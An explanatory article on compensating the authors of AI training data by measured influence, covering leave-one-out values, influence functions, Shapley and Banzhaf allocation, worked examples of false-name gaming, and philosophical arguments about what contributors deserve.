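# Paying for AI Training Data by Its Measured Influence

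## What it means to pay for training data by influence

Paying for training data by influence is a proposed way to compensate the people and organisations whose text, images or music were used to train an AI model. Someone estimates how much each contributor's data changed the model, or one of its outputs, and divides a sum of money in proportion to the estimates. A contributor is any person or organisation whose training data the developer might pay for, and the developer is the company that trains and operates the model.

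The main case is language models, whose developers have collected most of their text from the public internet at almost no cost. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, knew of no payment to the people who wrote that text, although some publishers and social media platforms have sold licences. Copyright lawsuits have added some urgency to the question of payment. According to *FU-AUTHOR* (2026), a paper on how influence-based payment schemes can fail, researchers and industry representatives are now proposing such schemes as a way to compensate authors.

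### How a model learns from text

A language model is in effect a very large formula. It takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The formula contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and training sets their values automatically.

A training example is one piece of the training data, such as a web page or a passage from a book. The training software gives the model the start of the passage and compares its prediction with the token that comes next. The loss measures how bad the prediction was, usually as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. If the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.20 after "The capital of France is", the loss on that token is 1.61. At 0.25, it would be 1.39. The gradient lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise or fall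 if that parameter changed slightly. The software adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then moves on to the next batch of examples. After trillions of tokens, each parameter has been influenced slightly by an enormous number of texts, so nobody can look up a contributor's share in the finished model.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes training as a series of stages. Pre-training gives the model a broad base of information from massive amounts of varied data. Post-training then refines the model using more specialised datasets, human judgements of its answers, and rewards for getting checkable tasks right. For Olmo 3, a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) lists 5.93 trillion tokens for the main pre-training stage and 45 billion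 for post-training, less than one percent as much.

Scraped web text is used mostly in pre-training, so most unpaid authors contributed to that stage. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in ability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. A developer can fairly object that web authors supplied neither, which might affect how much they receive.

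### The model without the data

Payment by influence rests on a counterfactual question: what would the model have been without this data? Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, put the question to neural networks, the kind of model that includes today's language models. The most direct way to answer it is to remove one contributor's data, train the model again and compare. The difference is the contributor's leave-one-out value:

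leave-one-out value of *i* = *v*(everyone's data) − *v*(everyone's data except *i*'s)

Here *v* is the utility function, which assigns a value to a model trained on a given set of data. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 test questions correctly, and a model trained without a medical publisher's texts answers 77 correctly. If utility is the number of correct answers, the publisher's leave-one-out value is 3. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, traces this old measure to the statisticians Cook and Weisberg, who called it case deletion diagnostics.

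Leave-one-out valuation is a poor basis for payment when contributors' data overlap. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) considers two copyright owners with nearly identical data. Removing either owner's data hardly changes the model, because the other's remains. Both leave-one-out values are therefore near zero, and neither owner receives anything, however much the model needed the material. For this reason, Wang and colleagues prefer the Shapley value, which averages a contributor's added value over all the orders in which contributors could join.

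The question also has more than one interpretation. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that influence depends on which behaviour one measures, how one changes the data (deleting it or only giving it less weight), and how one assumes training would then have gone. Leave-one-out specifies the last two by deleting the data and retraining the model.

Leave-one-out valuation is unaffordable because it requires retraining. With *n* contributors, it needs *n* + 1 trained models, one with all the data and one more for each contributor left out. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives unusually full figures for a model of 32 billion parameters, which is modest by current standards. Training took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 graphics processors, or $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. Leave-one-out values for a thousand contributors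 would cost about $2.75 billion and take some 150 years with the runs done one after another on the same cluster. A leading commercial system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch, and the web has far more than a thousand authors.

Even at that cost, the measurements would be rather poor. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so two runs on identical data give slightly different models. Leaving out one blogger's posts may well change the model less than chance does, and only averaging over repeated runs could separate the two effects. Wang and colleagues therefore expect their scheme to work best with a few owners who each have enough data to make a visible difference.

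Practical methods therefore estimate the effect of removal without retraining, often from gradients. The estimate for a piece of training data is called its influence score. These estimates cost less than retraining but are still expensive. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) points out that computing gradients for all the training data amounts to roughly one full pass of training, which often costs more than $1 million for a large language model. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) still treats removal as the gold-standard definition of influence, but considers it infeasible to compute exactly.

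### Worth to the model, effect on an output

Payment proposals measure two different things. Data valuation scores training data by its contribution to the model's overall usefulness. Data attribution, as *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) defines it, estimates how a particular output would change if a training example were removed or reweighted. Researchers do not use the two terms consistently. Choe and colleagues use "data valuation" for both, reasoning that leave-one-out underlies most attribution methods and is itself a way of assigning value.

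*What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) illustrates valuation with a thousand patients whose medical records train a model to predict heart disease. The utility is the model's accuracy on other patients. Under this approach, a record's value depends on the learning algorithm, the measure of performance and the other records in the set. The same record could therefore be worth more or less if the model had to predict the age at which the disease begins.

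For attribution, Wang and colleagues define the utility of a set of training data as the logarithm of the probability that a model trained on it would produce the output a user received. If owners were paid by this measure, their income would depend on what users ask for. Wang and colleagues tested the measure on a small language model of 410 million parameters, which they pre-trained on general web text and then fine-tuned on different combinations of five collections, treating each collection as if it had a single owner. When the target text was a medical abstract, a collection of medical abstracts scored highest, Wikipedia received a small score, and the proceedings of the European Parliament scored below zero. When the target was a set of simple mathematics problems, only Wikipedia scored at all well.

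A developer could use valuation to set a fixed fee for data that improved the model, and attribution to set a royalty each time someone uses the model. Adding up attributions over many outputs brings the two measures closer together, and Wang and colleagues suggest doing this on a sample of transactions. The measures can still favour different people. A large body of ordinary, well-written prose may help nearly every answer a little. The repair manual for a rare tractor may determine a dozen answers a year without changing any general test score.

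### The four decisions in a payment scheme

Any scheme has to settle how large the payment pool is, how to divide it, who counts as a contributor, and who measures influence. An influence score helps with dividing the pool. The other three questions have to be settled by bargaining, law or institutional design.

The clearest example is the size of the pool. Under the royalty rule of Wang and colleagues, the developer sets aside a fraction of its revenue for data and divides this pool among the data's owners in proportion to their scores. Say a model earns $1,000 and two novelists have scores of 3 and 1. If the fraction is 10 percent, they receive $75 and $25. If it is 40 percent, they receive $300 and $100 for the same scores. Wang and colleagues expect the developer to choose the fraction, though they also sketch a way to derive it by treating the developer as one more participant, without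 whom the model is worth nothing, and computing its Shapley value too. Where the owners' contributions simply add up, that calculation gives the developer half, regardless of what the computing or the writing cost. The half follows from the assumption that neither side can earn anything alone, not from any measurement of influence.

One could also base the size of the pool on what it would cost to write the text again. Kandpal and Raffel's deliberately low estimates of this cost for 64 language models were 10 to 1,000 times the cost of training. Only the wealthiest companies could pay that much up front, which is partly why Kandpal and Raffel suggest royalties.

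Payments can be divided by influence scores or by simpler rules, such as equal shares or payment by quantity of text. *AME* (2026), a proposal for markets in generative AI, rejects payment by quantity because, although it is easy to apply, it can't reflect differences in value. Influence scores can be negative, as with the parliamentary proceedings, so they need adjusting before they can be used to divide money. Wang and colleagues count a negative score as zero so that no contributor owes money.

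An influence score is attached to a piece of data and doesn't identify whom to pay. Kandpal and Raffel note that web crawls usually record a page's address and the time of access but not who wrote it. Web pages can name their author in a standard hidden field, but few sites use it that way, and a name alone would not tell a developer where to send the money. Even when the author is known, a publisher or platform may claim the payment. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) describes a conflict between working authors, who want to maximise their earnings, and intermediaries, who want to maximise their own cut. *AME* adds people who supply models and prompts to the possible payees. The ethics statement of *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026), a paper on image models,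 warns that attribution scores alone do not establish copying or entitlement to compensation.

Measuring influence requires the training data and, for gradient methods, the model's parameters. Commercial developers hold both, and as Wührl and colleagues observe, they do not even disclose what they trained on, so a contributor who receives a low score cannot check it. The developer can also gain from low scores for authors it would have to pay. *FU-AUTHOR* describes ways for a developer to keep the value of authors' works while shifting scores towards copyright-free data, without breaking the attribution rules. An outside auditor would have less reason to skew the scores, but would need access that contributors lack today.

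### From explaining models to paying contributors

Koh and Liang brought influence functions from statistics to neural networks in 2017 to explain predictions, debug models and find errors in datasets, not to pay for data. An influence function uses gradients to approximate how a model would change if one training example had slightly more or less weight. They used it because retraining for each removed example was "prohibitively slow". On a simple classifier of handwritten digits, the estimates closely matched the results of actually removing examples and retraining.

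Ghorbani and Zou introduced the question of compensation in 2019. They began by suggesting that people should be paid for the data they generate, and proposed Data Shapley, which applies the Shapley value to training data, as an equitable way to value it. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) names them and Jia and colleagues, who also published in 2019, as the pioneers of this approach. One of Ghorbani and Zou's tests used the records of 1,000 patients and a basic statistical model, which a computer can refit many times, whereas refitting a large language model that often is infeasible.

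*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied influence functions to language models of up to 52 billion parameters. The largest earlier application had been to image models of 300 million parameters. The purpose was again to understand models, and the study covered only pre-trained ones. The researchers could search only a fraction of the training text, so they probably missed some of the most influential passages.

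Royalty proposals for generative models soon followed. *Computational Copyright* (2023) dealt with music and contrasted streaming, where the service has a record of which song it played, with generative models, which make something new out of many recordings. Wang and colleagues' proposal covered text and images. Choe and colleagues started from the complaint that data providers go uncredited, and worked on how much computation the scores require. They ran their method on a language model of 8 billion parameters with a dataset of one billion tokens; Olmo 3's pre-training used nearly six thousand times as much text.

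By 2026 some researchers were asking what the scores should be for. Wührl and colleagues argue that no single attribution method can serve everyone, because a novelist may accept training on their work only for money, while an academic may let a model use a paper for free but want a citation. They want the parties to negotiate the purpose before choosing a method.

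## The case for paying contributors what their data contributes

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, describes a large AI model as a collaboration among the people who supplied its training data. In his talk *Data Dignity and the Inversion of AI* (2023), he proposed explaining a model's results by calculating how much particular inputs influenced them. "Data dignity" refers to a wider programme, which *Community by Design* (2025) defines as fair pay, recognition and decent working conditions for the people who produce data. The fairness argument for paying by influence follows from seeing a model as a collaboration. Contributors helped to make something valuable, so they deserve a share of its value, and those who helped more deserve a larger share.

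*Dream machine* (2026), a commentary on the British copyright debate, reports that some creators also fear AI systems will replace the people whose unpaid work they were trained on, moving wealth from many working artists to a few technology companies.

So far, contributors have received very little. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala et al., 2026) lists 73 publicly reported data deals. Only 16 had a published price, totalling about $677 million. Six deals mentioned sharing revenue with the people who produced the data, and the only one with a known value was worth $2,500. Reddit had earned $203 million from licences by early 2024 and paid nothing to the volunteers who wrote the posts.

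*The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) reports that seven deals in a sample of 24 large ones paid the original creators. Journalists at Le Monde receive 25 percent of the deal revenue because their union bargained for it, and HarperCollins splits its fees equally with authors. These flat shares don't depend on how much any one article or book influenced a model. Jia and colleagues favor dividing the proceeds of pooled data by something like the Shapley value, reasoning that contributors who think a division is unfair may refuse to take part.

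### What the text would cost to write

Kandpal and Raffel judge fairness by the labour that goes into training text. They estimate what it would cost to write the text again, counting words and ignoring quality. They assume a writer who produces 30 words a minute and earns $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. Thirty words a minute is a slow typing speed, but it leaves no time for thought. At that rate their own paper would have taken about two hours to write, and they note that it took considerably longer.

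This is about a fifth of a cent per word, or $4 for a 2,000-word blog post and $150 for a novel. The 40 million words of the Encyclopaedia Britannica would cost $85,560. Producing its fifteenth edition cost $32 million before printing, nearly 400 times as much.

Even at these rates, the text for GPT-4 would have cost about 300 times as much as the training, and the text for DeepSeek-V3 about 6,000 times as much, although a high ratio can also mean that a developer trained its model cheaply. Eight of ten organisations that had recently trained large models would have owed more than a tenth of their annual revenue, and three of those eight would have owed more than all of it.

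These figures are replacement costs and do not measure influence. The hundredth retelling of a news story costs as much to rewrite as the first, even if the model learns nothing from it. The method also charges every developer the full cost of writing the text, though its authors wrote it only once and usually for some other purpose. The figures are good evidence that developers obtained something expensive for almost nothing, but a developer who had to pay these amounts would surely have bought much less text.

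Kandpal and Raffel think it might be reasonable to pay more for more useful text. But they consider many existing valuation methods impractical for large language models, and they expect the methods that need little compute, which compare a model's output with its training text, to be too inaccurate to set pay. Under the royalties they suggest, contributors would share in any great success but get little from a model that earned little.

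### Keeping good data coming

Paying contributors may also be in developers' own interest. *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (2025) warns that companies that use creators' work without paying risk depleting the sources their systems depend on.

The evidence is mixed. *Good Question!* (2026) reviews it and reports that activity on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, fell sharply after the release of ChatGPT. Reddit's programming communities, where members have stronger social ties, had no comparable drop. Stack Overflow's decline is weak evidence about payment, because the site had never paid for answers and its users could now get them from a chatbot. Wührl and colleagues also mention reports that the site was in trouble before ChatGPT. The image-sharing site Unsplash is a more relevant case. Its photographers uploaded less and left at higher rates after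 their pictures went into an AI training dataset. They seem to have been reacting to the use itself, though the case doesn't show whether payment would have kept them.

*Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) further complicates the argument with an economic model in which creators have little reason to invest in their work if developers can take it freely. Strong property rights don't fully solve the problem, because a dominant AI company can pay less than is needed to elicit the best work. The shortfall is greatest for the most original creators, since the company prefers representative data. Dai and colleagues propose an intermediary that bargains for all creators together and divides the proceeds according to each one's contribution to the social surplus. They assume that the intermediary knows those contributions, but a real one would have to estimate them.

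In *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026) model a platform that sells both creators' work and the output of an AI system trained on it, as some stock-photo sites do. The model has two creators, one better than the other. If the platform pays creators only for sales, it must set prices at which the weaker creator sells enough to stay, because if she left she would take her training data with her. If it must also share its AI revenue, that income is enough to keep her. The platform then raises the price of creators' work, and her sales fall to zero. She still supplies data and is better off, but consumers are worse off.

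This result depends on how the platform divides the AI revenue. With equal shares, even a creator whose data adds little has reason to stay. Luo and colleagues find that if the platform instead weights payment by contribution, the creator whose data is less useful may leave. Paying by influence could therefore shrink the supply of data that it was meant to protect. This loss could matter to a developer even if the data adds little now, because redundant data can become useful when other sources disappear.

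Payment can also attract AI-generated material. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) warns that, without good detection tools, creators may submit large volumes of it to claim a larger share. Developers' own synthetic data may also weaken the case for payment by reducing their need for new human writing. Wührl and colleagues can't rule this out, but they point out that facts, tastes and language keep changing and that people have to supply the changes.

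The supply argument is easy to confuse with the fairness argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* distinguishes incentive payments, which encourage future work, from payments people deserve for past work. No payment can encourage someone to write a book that already exists. For future books, the right incentive is whatever sum gets them written, which may be far more or far less than a share based on influence.

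### Credit, money and control

Published influence scores could show whose work a model depends on. Hardinges and Bejan (2026) write in *Attribution in the Age of AI* that attribution provides evidence for a claim, shows respect for the source, and brings the source visitors and money. They cite a study in which more than 30 percent of answers from leading search-enabled language models named no source. Much of their optimism concerns systems that look up documents while answering. These systems can record what they retrieve, but training leaves no such record.

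Readers may also find the scores hard to interpret. Wührl and colleagues separate three criteria for attribution: the output resembles a work, the work causally influenced the model, or the developer used the work at all. A passage that influenced an answer may seem unrelated to it, while a similar passage may have had no effect. If the purpose is only to acknowledge contributors, a public list of training sources would be enough and would cost less than calculating influence.

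Creators also have different motives, which Wührl and colleagues group into money, social standing and intrinsic aims such as advancing a cause or adding to public knowledge. A blanket licence can satisfy some financial motives without tracing individual works, but building a reputation requires tracing, because nobody becomes known as an expert through anonymous contributions. Motives vary even among travel bloggers. The kind of similarity that matters to creators also varies. A programmer may care about an algorithm, an academic about a claim, and a novelist about style.

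Payment does not give contributors control over how their work is used. Wührl and colleagues trace the current protests to developers' failure to disclose what data they use, which prevents creators from exercising their rights. A high influence score and the payment it brings do not help a novelist who wants to refuse permission or to object when a chatbot misrepresents a book.

Their example is a writing assistant that rewards authors in several ways. Authors receive a licence fee whenever a developer trains on their work. They also receive credit and a very small payment when the assistant suggests something substantially similar to a rare element of it, such as an unusual plot. If several works match, the oldest takes precedence, so that nobody gains by making copies. None of these rewards requires an estimate of causal influence. Wührl and colleagues add that even reliable valuation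 would leave the imbalance of power between individuals and large companies in place. Contributors would have better arguments, but valuation alone would not let them compel a company to respond.

### From contributing to deserving

Even perfectly accurate scores would not settle the moral question of whether people deserve pay according to the value of what they contribute. Philosophers have long argued over this idea, known as the contribution principle, in the case of wages. Economists usually measure a worker's contribution as the difference between output with and without that worker, which closely resembles a leave-one-out value.

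The philosopher Evan Behrle argues against the contribution principle in *Desert and Economic Interdependence* with an imaginary case. A hundred workers build a magical house that multiplies whatever they put inside by one hundred. Each brings some mud or thatch, but the house would have gone up even if any one of them had brought nothing. Ninety-nine of the workers then put in one bushel of wheat each and the last puts in ten, so the house turns their 109 bushels into 10,900. Without the last worker there would be 1,000 fewer bushels, and without any one of the others there would be 100 fewer. The principle therefore gives the last worker ten times as much as each of the rest. Behrle thinks this is too unequal, because all the workers built the house, and their work on it isn't counted in anyone's individual contribution.

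A language model is in some ways like the house. Suppose one person has written the only guide to repairing a certain loom. The guide is useful to the model because the model has already learned English and basic mechanics from billions of ordinary pages. Removing any one of those pages would change almost nothing, so their authors score close to zero, and the guide's author gets the credit for every good answer about the loom. The comparison with the house is weaker when the contributors are a few large publishers, since removing one publisher's whole archive might visibly affect how well the model uses the rest.

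Dividing a fixed payment pool in proportion to such scores makes matters worse. Behrle supposes that 99 workers each make a difference of 0.001 percent to the effect of the house and that the last makes a difference of 0.1 percent. These differences add up to less than 0.2 percent of the effect, yet if the workers divide the entire product in proportion to them, the last worker takes half. A developer who scales up tiny leave-one-out values until they exhaust the pool would do much the same.

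The Shapley value avoids this scaling because its shares already add up to the whole. Behrle objects that calculating it requires asking what an investment-bank analyst would add as the first worker in an economy, when no such job could exist. This objection is weaker for data, because training a model on the loom guide alone is a meaningful experiment, even though the model would be useless.

Luck is another difficulty for a theory about what people deserve because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, their productivity depends on many things outside their control. The guide's author would lose most of the score if a stranger published a second guide, although the first would be no worse. Herzog's *Just Wages in Which Markets?* summarises a related point by the philosopher Joseph Heath, that market prices are supposed to signal what is scarce, not to reward contributions. Herzog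 objects that actual wages also reflect power and social custom, so questions of justice remain. Heath's point also applies to influence scores, which may help a developer decide which data to buy next even if they are a poor measure of what anyone deserves.

### Other grounds for payment

Suppose twenty editors spend eight years on a dictionary of four million words, and dozens of other sources contain the same definitions. A ferry mechanic spends five minutes writing a 150-word forum post about restarting a discontinued engine, a procedure nobody else has ever written down. The developer trains on both works. If the developer pays by leave-one-out value, the dictionary earns almost nothing, while the post earns something, provided the utility function includes questions about the engine.

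Paying by effort would overwhelmingly favour the editors. At Kandpal and Raffel's rates, the dictionary would cost about $8,560 and the post 32 cents, not counting the research that took up most of the eight years. But effort is hard to verify, and a rule that rewarded it would pay slow writers more than quick ones and would pay for a ninetieth dictionary even if nobody needed it.

If readers now ask a chatbot what words mean, compensating people for harm may also favour the dictionary's editors over the mechanic, who has lost nothing. But using this particular dictionary did not cause the loss, since the model would have learned the definitions elsewhere. A rival publisher that kept its dictionary out of the training data would lose readers as well. If payment is based on harm, the developer may owe money to people who contributed nothing.

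If consent is what matters, an author's claim depends on what they agreed to. In Robert Nozick's theory of justice, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, people are entitled to what they acquired justly or received from someone entitled to give it. A publisher that refused permission has a complaint even if its influence score is low. The mechanic probably accepted the forum's terms with a click and may have no claim, despite writing the more influential text. Such consent is often weak. Jia and colleagues describe platforms whose standard terms grant broad rights of reuse, and Kandpal and Raffel cite evidence that developers routinely ignore the file websites use to ask crawlers to stay away.

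Nozick also doubted that mixing one's labour with something is enough to own it. Someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea, for example, does not come to own the sea. He thought ownership could follow when the labour makes the thing more valuable, so an author who claims to own part of a model would still have to show that their work contributed to its value.

Equal membership would give the publisher and the mechanic the same amount, or perhaps every citizen the same. Left-libertarian philosophers such as Hillel Steiner defend equal shares in the value of natural resources. A dictionary is not a natural resource, but no single person made the language it describes. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) argues that the wealth generated from collective data should benefit society at large, and that valuation scores can inform redistribution but are not a basis for property rights.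 Equal shares would also suit the part of a model's value that contributors created only together. But an equal share gives the mechanic no financial reason to write the next post.

### Whether developers owe anything

Kandpal and Raffel give a fair account of the opposing view. In their example, a software engineer reads a blog post about the programming language Rust, uses it to make her company's software much faster, and gets a promotion. Few people would say that she owes the blogger money. On this view, AI developers don't owe contributors money either, because they also learn from published work and make something new with it.

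One reply is that a language model absorbs and recombines writing on a scale that no human learner could match. Another is that the engineer does not go on to compete with the blogger for readers. Both have some force, but they rest on scale and harm and don't support the idea that influence alone creates a debt, because the post influenced the engineer a great deal. Some developers also restrict learning from their own work. Wührl and colleagues point out that OpenAI's terms forbid other developers to train on the output of its models.

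American courts have not settled whether training AI on copyrighted work is fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Dai and colleagues compare two rulings from 2025. In a case against Anthropic, the court held that training on books the company had bought was fair use, but that its use of books downloaded from pirate sites was not. In a case against Meta, another judge accepted training on pirated books as fair use, but stressed that better evidence from the authors who sued could have changed the outcome. Neither ruling settles what developers ought to pay, because it may be fair to pay for a use even when the law doesn't require it.

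Compulsory payment would also have drawbacks. Kandpal and Raffel acknowledge the fear that it would shut out smaller research groups and start-ups and so reinforce monopolies. Some contributors have arguably been compensated already. Jia and colleagues discuss the common bargain in which people give up their data for a free service, though few of those people can have expected the data to train a commercial model.

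Finally, data is only one source of a model's value. Developers supply computation and engineering, and users supply conversations, ratings and good questions. Suppose a model earns $100 but would earn nothing if it lacked either its data or its computation. By the leave-one-out measure, the contributors and the developer can each claim the full $100.

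## Dividing a model's value with the Shapley value

Shapley values always add up to the total being divided, unlike leave-one-out values. In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the rule for calculating them in games where players gain by cooperating. When the rule is applied to training data, the players are the contributors, and each contributor's share depends on what every possible group of them could have achieved without the rest.

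### From groups to payments

The calculation requires the value of the utility function *v* for every group of contributors, from nobody to everyone. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, describe *v* as a learning algorithm that turns the group's data into a model, followed by a performance measure that turns the model into a score. Both steps involve choices that can change who earns most. By convention *v*(nobody) is zero, so *v*(*S*) is the improvement that the group *S* brings over a model with none of the contributors' data.

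A contributor's added value to a group is the utility with the contributor minus the utility without. A semivalue is a weighted average of these differences over all the groups that the contributor could join:

value of *i* = sum, over every group *S* without *i*, of *w*(*s*) × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

Here *s* is the number of contributors in *S*. The weight *w* depends only on that number and never on who the members are, and the weights of all the groups together add up to 1. With *n* contributors, the three best-known semivalues use these weights:

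- Shapley: *w*(*s*) = *s*! (*n* − *s* − 1)! / *n*!
- Banzhaf: *w*(*s*) = 1 / 2^(*n* − 1)
- Leave-one-out: *w*(*s*) = 1 if *s* = *n* − 1, and 0 otherwise

The Shapley weight of a group *S* is the probability that exactly the members of *S* come before contributor *i* when the contributors join one at a time in random order. Contributor *i* is equally likely to join at any position, so each group size gets the same total weight. The Banzhaf value, which comes from the study of voting power, instead gives every group the same weight, as if each of the other contributors tossed a coin to decide whether to join. Middle-sized groups then get the most total weight because there are more of them.

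*Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) gives the weights applied to a player's contribution in a three-player game. The Shapley value gives a third of the weight each to joining nobody, joining one other player and joining both. The Banzhaf value gives the same cases a quarter, a half and a quarter, and leave-one-out gives all the weight to joining both.

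### What the axioms mean for a contributor

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four conditions, known as axioms.

Efficiency requires the shares to add up to the full value of the model trained on everyone's data, so one contributor can gain only at the expense of others.

Symmetry requires equal pay for two contributors who would add the same value to every group. A national newspaper and an unknown blogger with equally useful text would receive the same payment, whatever the text cost to write.

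Under the null-player axiom, a contributor whose data adds no value to any group of contributors receives no payment, even if the model was trained on that data. A contributor whose text duplicates someone else's still earns a payment, because the text would help any group that lacked the other copy.

Linearity requires that when a developer adds two utility functions, each contributor's payment for the combined function equals the sum of their payments for the two. A contributor's pay for a thousand answers is then the sum of their pay for each answer, however the developer groups them.

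The Banzhaf value satisfies symmetry, linearity and the null-player axiom but, like leave-one-out, not efficiency. In place of efficiency, it ensures that two contributors who merge into one receive exactly the total they would have received separately.

All four axioms take the utility function and the list of contributors as given, so they don't correct for a utility function that measures the wrong thing or a person listed under two names.

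### Two holders of the same material

Suppose A and B hold the same material and C holds something different. Any group that includes A or B gets 60 from their material, and C adds 40 to any group, so all three together make 100.

Leave-one-out gives C 40 and gives A and B nothing, because A and B have identical data. A adds 60 in the half of the possible orders where it comes before B and nothing in the other half, so its Shapley value is the average, 30. B also receives 30, and C receives 40. The Banzhaf value happens to give the same amounts here.

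If A registers the same material under a second name, the model is no better, but there are three identical holders. Each comes first among the three in a third of the orders, so each receives a Shapley value of 20. A collects 40 in total, and B's share falls to 20.

Each identical holder has a Banzhaf value of 15, because it adds 60 only to the quarter of groups that contain neither of the other two. A's two names collect 30, as before. But the payments now total only 85 of the 100, so a developer who has promised to distribute a fixed pool would have to scale them up, and A would gain again.

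| Rule | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Shapley | 30 | 30 | 40 | 100 |
| Banzhaf | 30 | 30 | 40 | 100 |
| Shapley, A under two names | 40 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Banzhaf, A under two names | 30 | 15 | 40 | 85 |
| The same, rescaled to 100 | 35.3 | 17.6 | 47.1 | 100 |

A's total Shapley value rises to 45 with three names and 48 with four. As A adds more names, the total approaches 60, which is what A's material would be worth if nobody else had contributed. Han and colleagues prove that this pattern holds whenever data has diminishing returns and an extra copy adds nothing to a group that already has one. Under those conditions, the copier's total never falls as copies are added, it approaches the stand-alone value, and the first copy brings the largest gain.

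They prove that under the unscaled Banzhaf value, making one copy leaves the copier's total unchanged and making more reduces it towards zero. In the example, A would collect 22.5 with three names and 15 with four. Rescaling weakens this protection but does not remove it. A would receive 32.1 with three names, more than the 30 it would receive honestly, but only 25.5 with four.

Under the unscaled Banzhaf value, A can still halve B's pay by adding a second name at no cost to itself, which could appeal to a publisher that wants to damage a rival. B could respond by adding a second name too. Under the Shapley value, both would then be back at 30, and the developer would have five names to value instead of three.

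### Splitting one collection over several accounts

A contributor can also gain without copying anything. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, consider a model that is worth 1 if it has data from both A and B, and 0 otherwise. A and B each have a Shapley value of one half. If A splits its data between two accounts so that the model needs both parts as well as B's data, all three accounts are equally necessary. Each then receives a third, so A collects two thirds. Data can be complementary in this way when, for instance, one provider owns both halves of a set of translations.

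Burnat and Davidson use this example to show that no rule can both pay every registered account its exact Shapley value and guarantee that nobody gains by opening more accounts. Paying exact Shapley values raises the owner's total payment from one half before the split to two thirds after it, which violates the guarantee. A developer who knows which accounts have the same owner can avoid the problem by valuing owners instead of accounts.

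Where ownership is unknown, they propose using software to group identical or very similar items into clusters, keep a representative version of each, and calculate the Shapley value of the clusters. In the example of A, B and C, the three identical registrations would form one cluster worth 60, however many names A used. The 60 still has to be divided, and if each name gets an equal part, A collects 40 again. Clustering stops a copier from taking value from the rest of the market, but protecting B also requires evidence of who owns what.

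The main experiment used a simple classifier and artificial data from eight providers with 60 examples each. A provider that copied examples and spread them over several accounts raised its Shapley payment to 1.74 times the honest amount, and clustering reduced this to 0.96 times. When the provider instead split its data over three accounts without copying, its payment rose to 1.60 times the honest amount. Clustering did not reduce this gain because the parts did not resemble each other, and only knowing exactly who owned each account removed it.

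Burnat and Davidson also tested news articles, with four providers of 50 articles each. Near-copies raised the payment to 1.72 times the honest amount. A moderate similarity threshold caught them, but a strict one did not. The near-copies were made by adding a little random noise to the numbers that represented each article, so the result may not hold for real paraphrases. Loosening the threshold to catch more disguised copies can also merge unrelated providers. In the artificial data, a loose threshold raised the gain from splitting to 1.84.

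A fee for each account would limit the practice. In the example with C, A gains 10 from a second name, 5 from a third and 3 from a fourth, so a fee above 10 would deter A from adding any of them. It would also keep out any honest contributor who expects to earn less than the fee.

### The Shapley royalty share

Wang and colleagues apply the Shapley value to one generated output at a time. Their utility is the logarithm of the output's probability given the user's prompt. It is easiest to read as a comparison with a model trained only on public-domain material, showing how many times more likely the output becomes after adding a group's data to the training set. Measured in bits, the utility rises by 1 each time the probability doubles.

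Suppose the public-domain model has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a certain paragraph. Adding novelist X's books raises the chance to four in a million, a gain of 2 bits. Adding only novelist Y's books doesn't change it, but adding both collections raises it to eight in a million, a gain of 3 bits. X adds 2 bits when joining first and 3 when joining second, so X's Shapley value is the average, 2.5 bits. Y adds 0 bits when joining first and 1 when joining second, so Y's Shapley value is 0.5 bits.

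In proportion to these values, X's royalty share is 83 cents of each dollar in the payment pool and Y's is 17 cents.

Besides the small language model described earlier, Wang and colleagues tested image models. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, on different combinations of paintings by Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt, and did the same with the logos of four brands. The method gave the largest share to the artist or brand that a picture imitated, and spread the shares among several painters when the request was to blend their styles. Its rankings for the language model were similarly sensible. For text from a question-and-answer network with a lot of programming, the owner of a code collection ranked first. For a medical abstract, an owner who had parliamentary proceedings, court documents and medical grant records scored much higher than one who had only the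 proceedings.

These tests check the ranking of owners in cases where the right answer is obvious. They are not evidence that a share of 60 percent is more accurate than one of 45 percent. The image results also measure only what fine-tuning added. Stable Diffusion had already been trained on a huge collection of web images, which very likely included famous paintings by all four artists.

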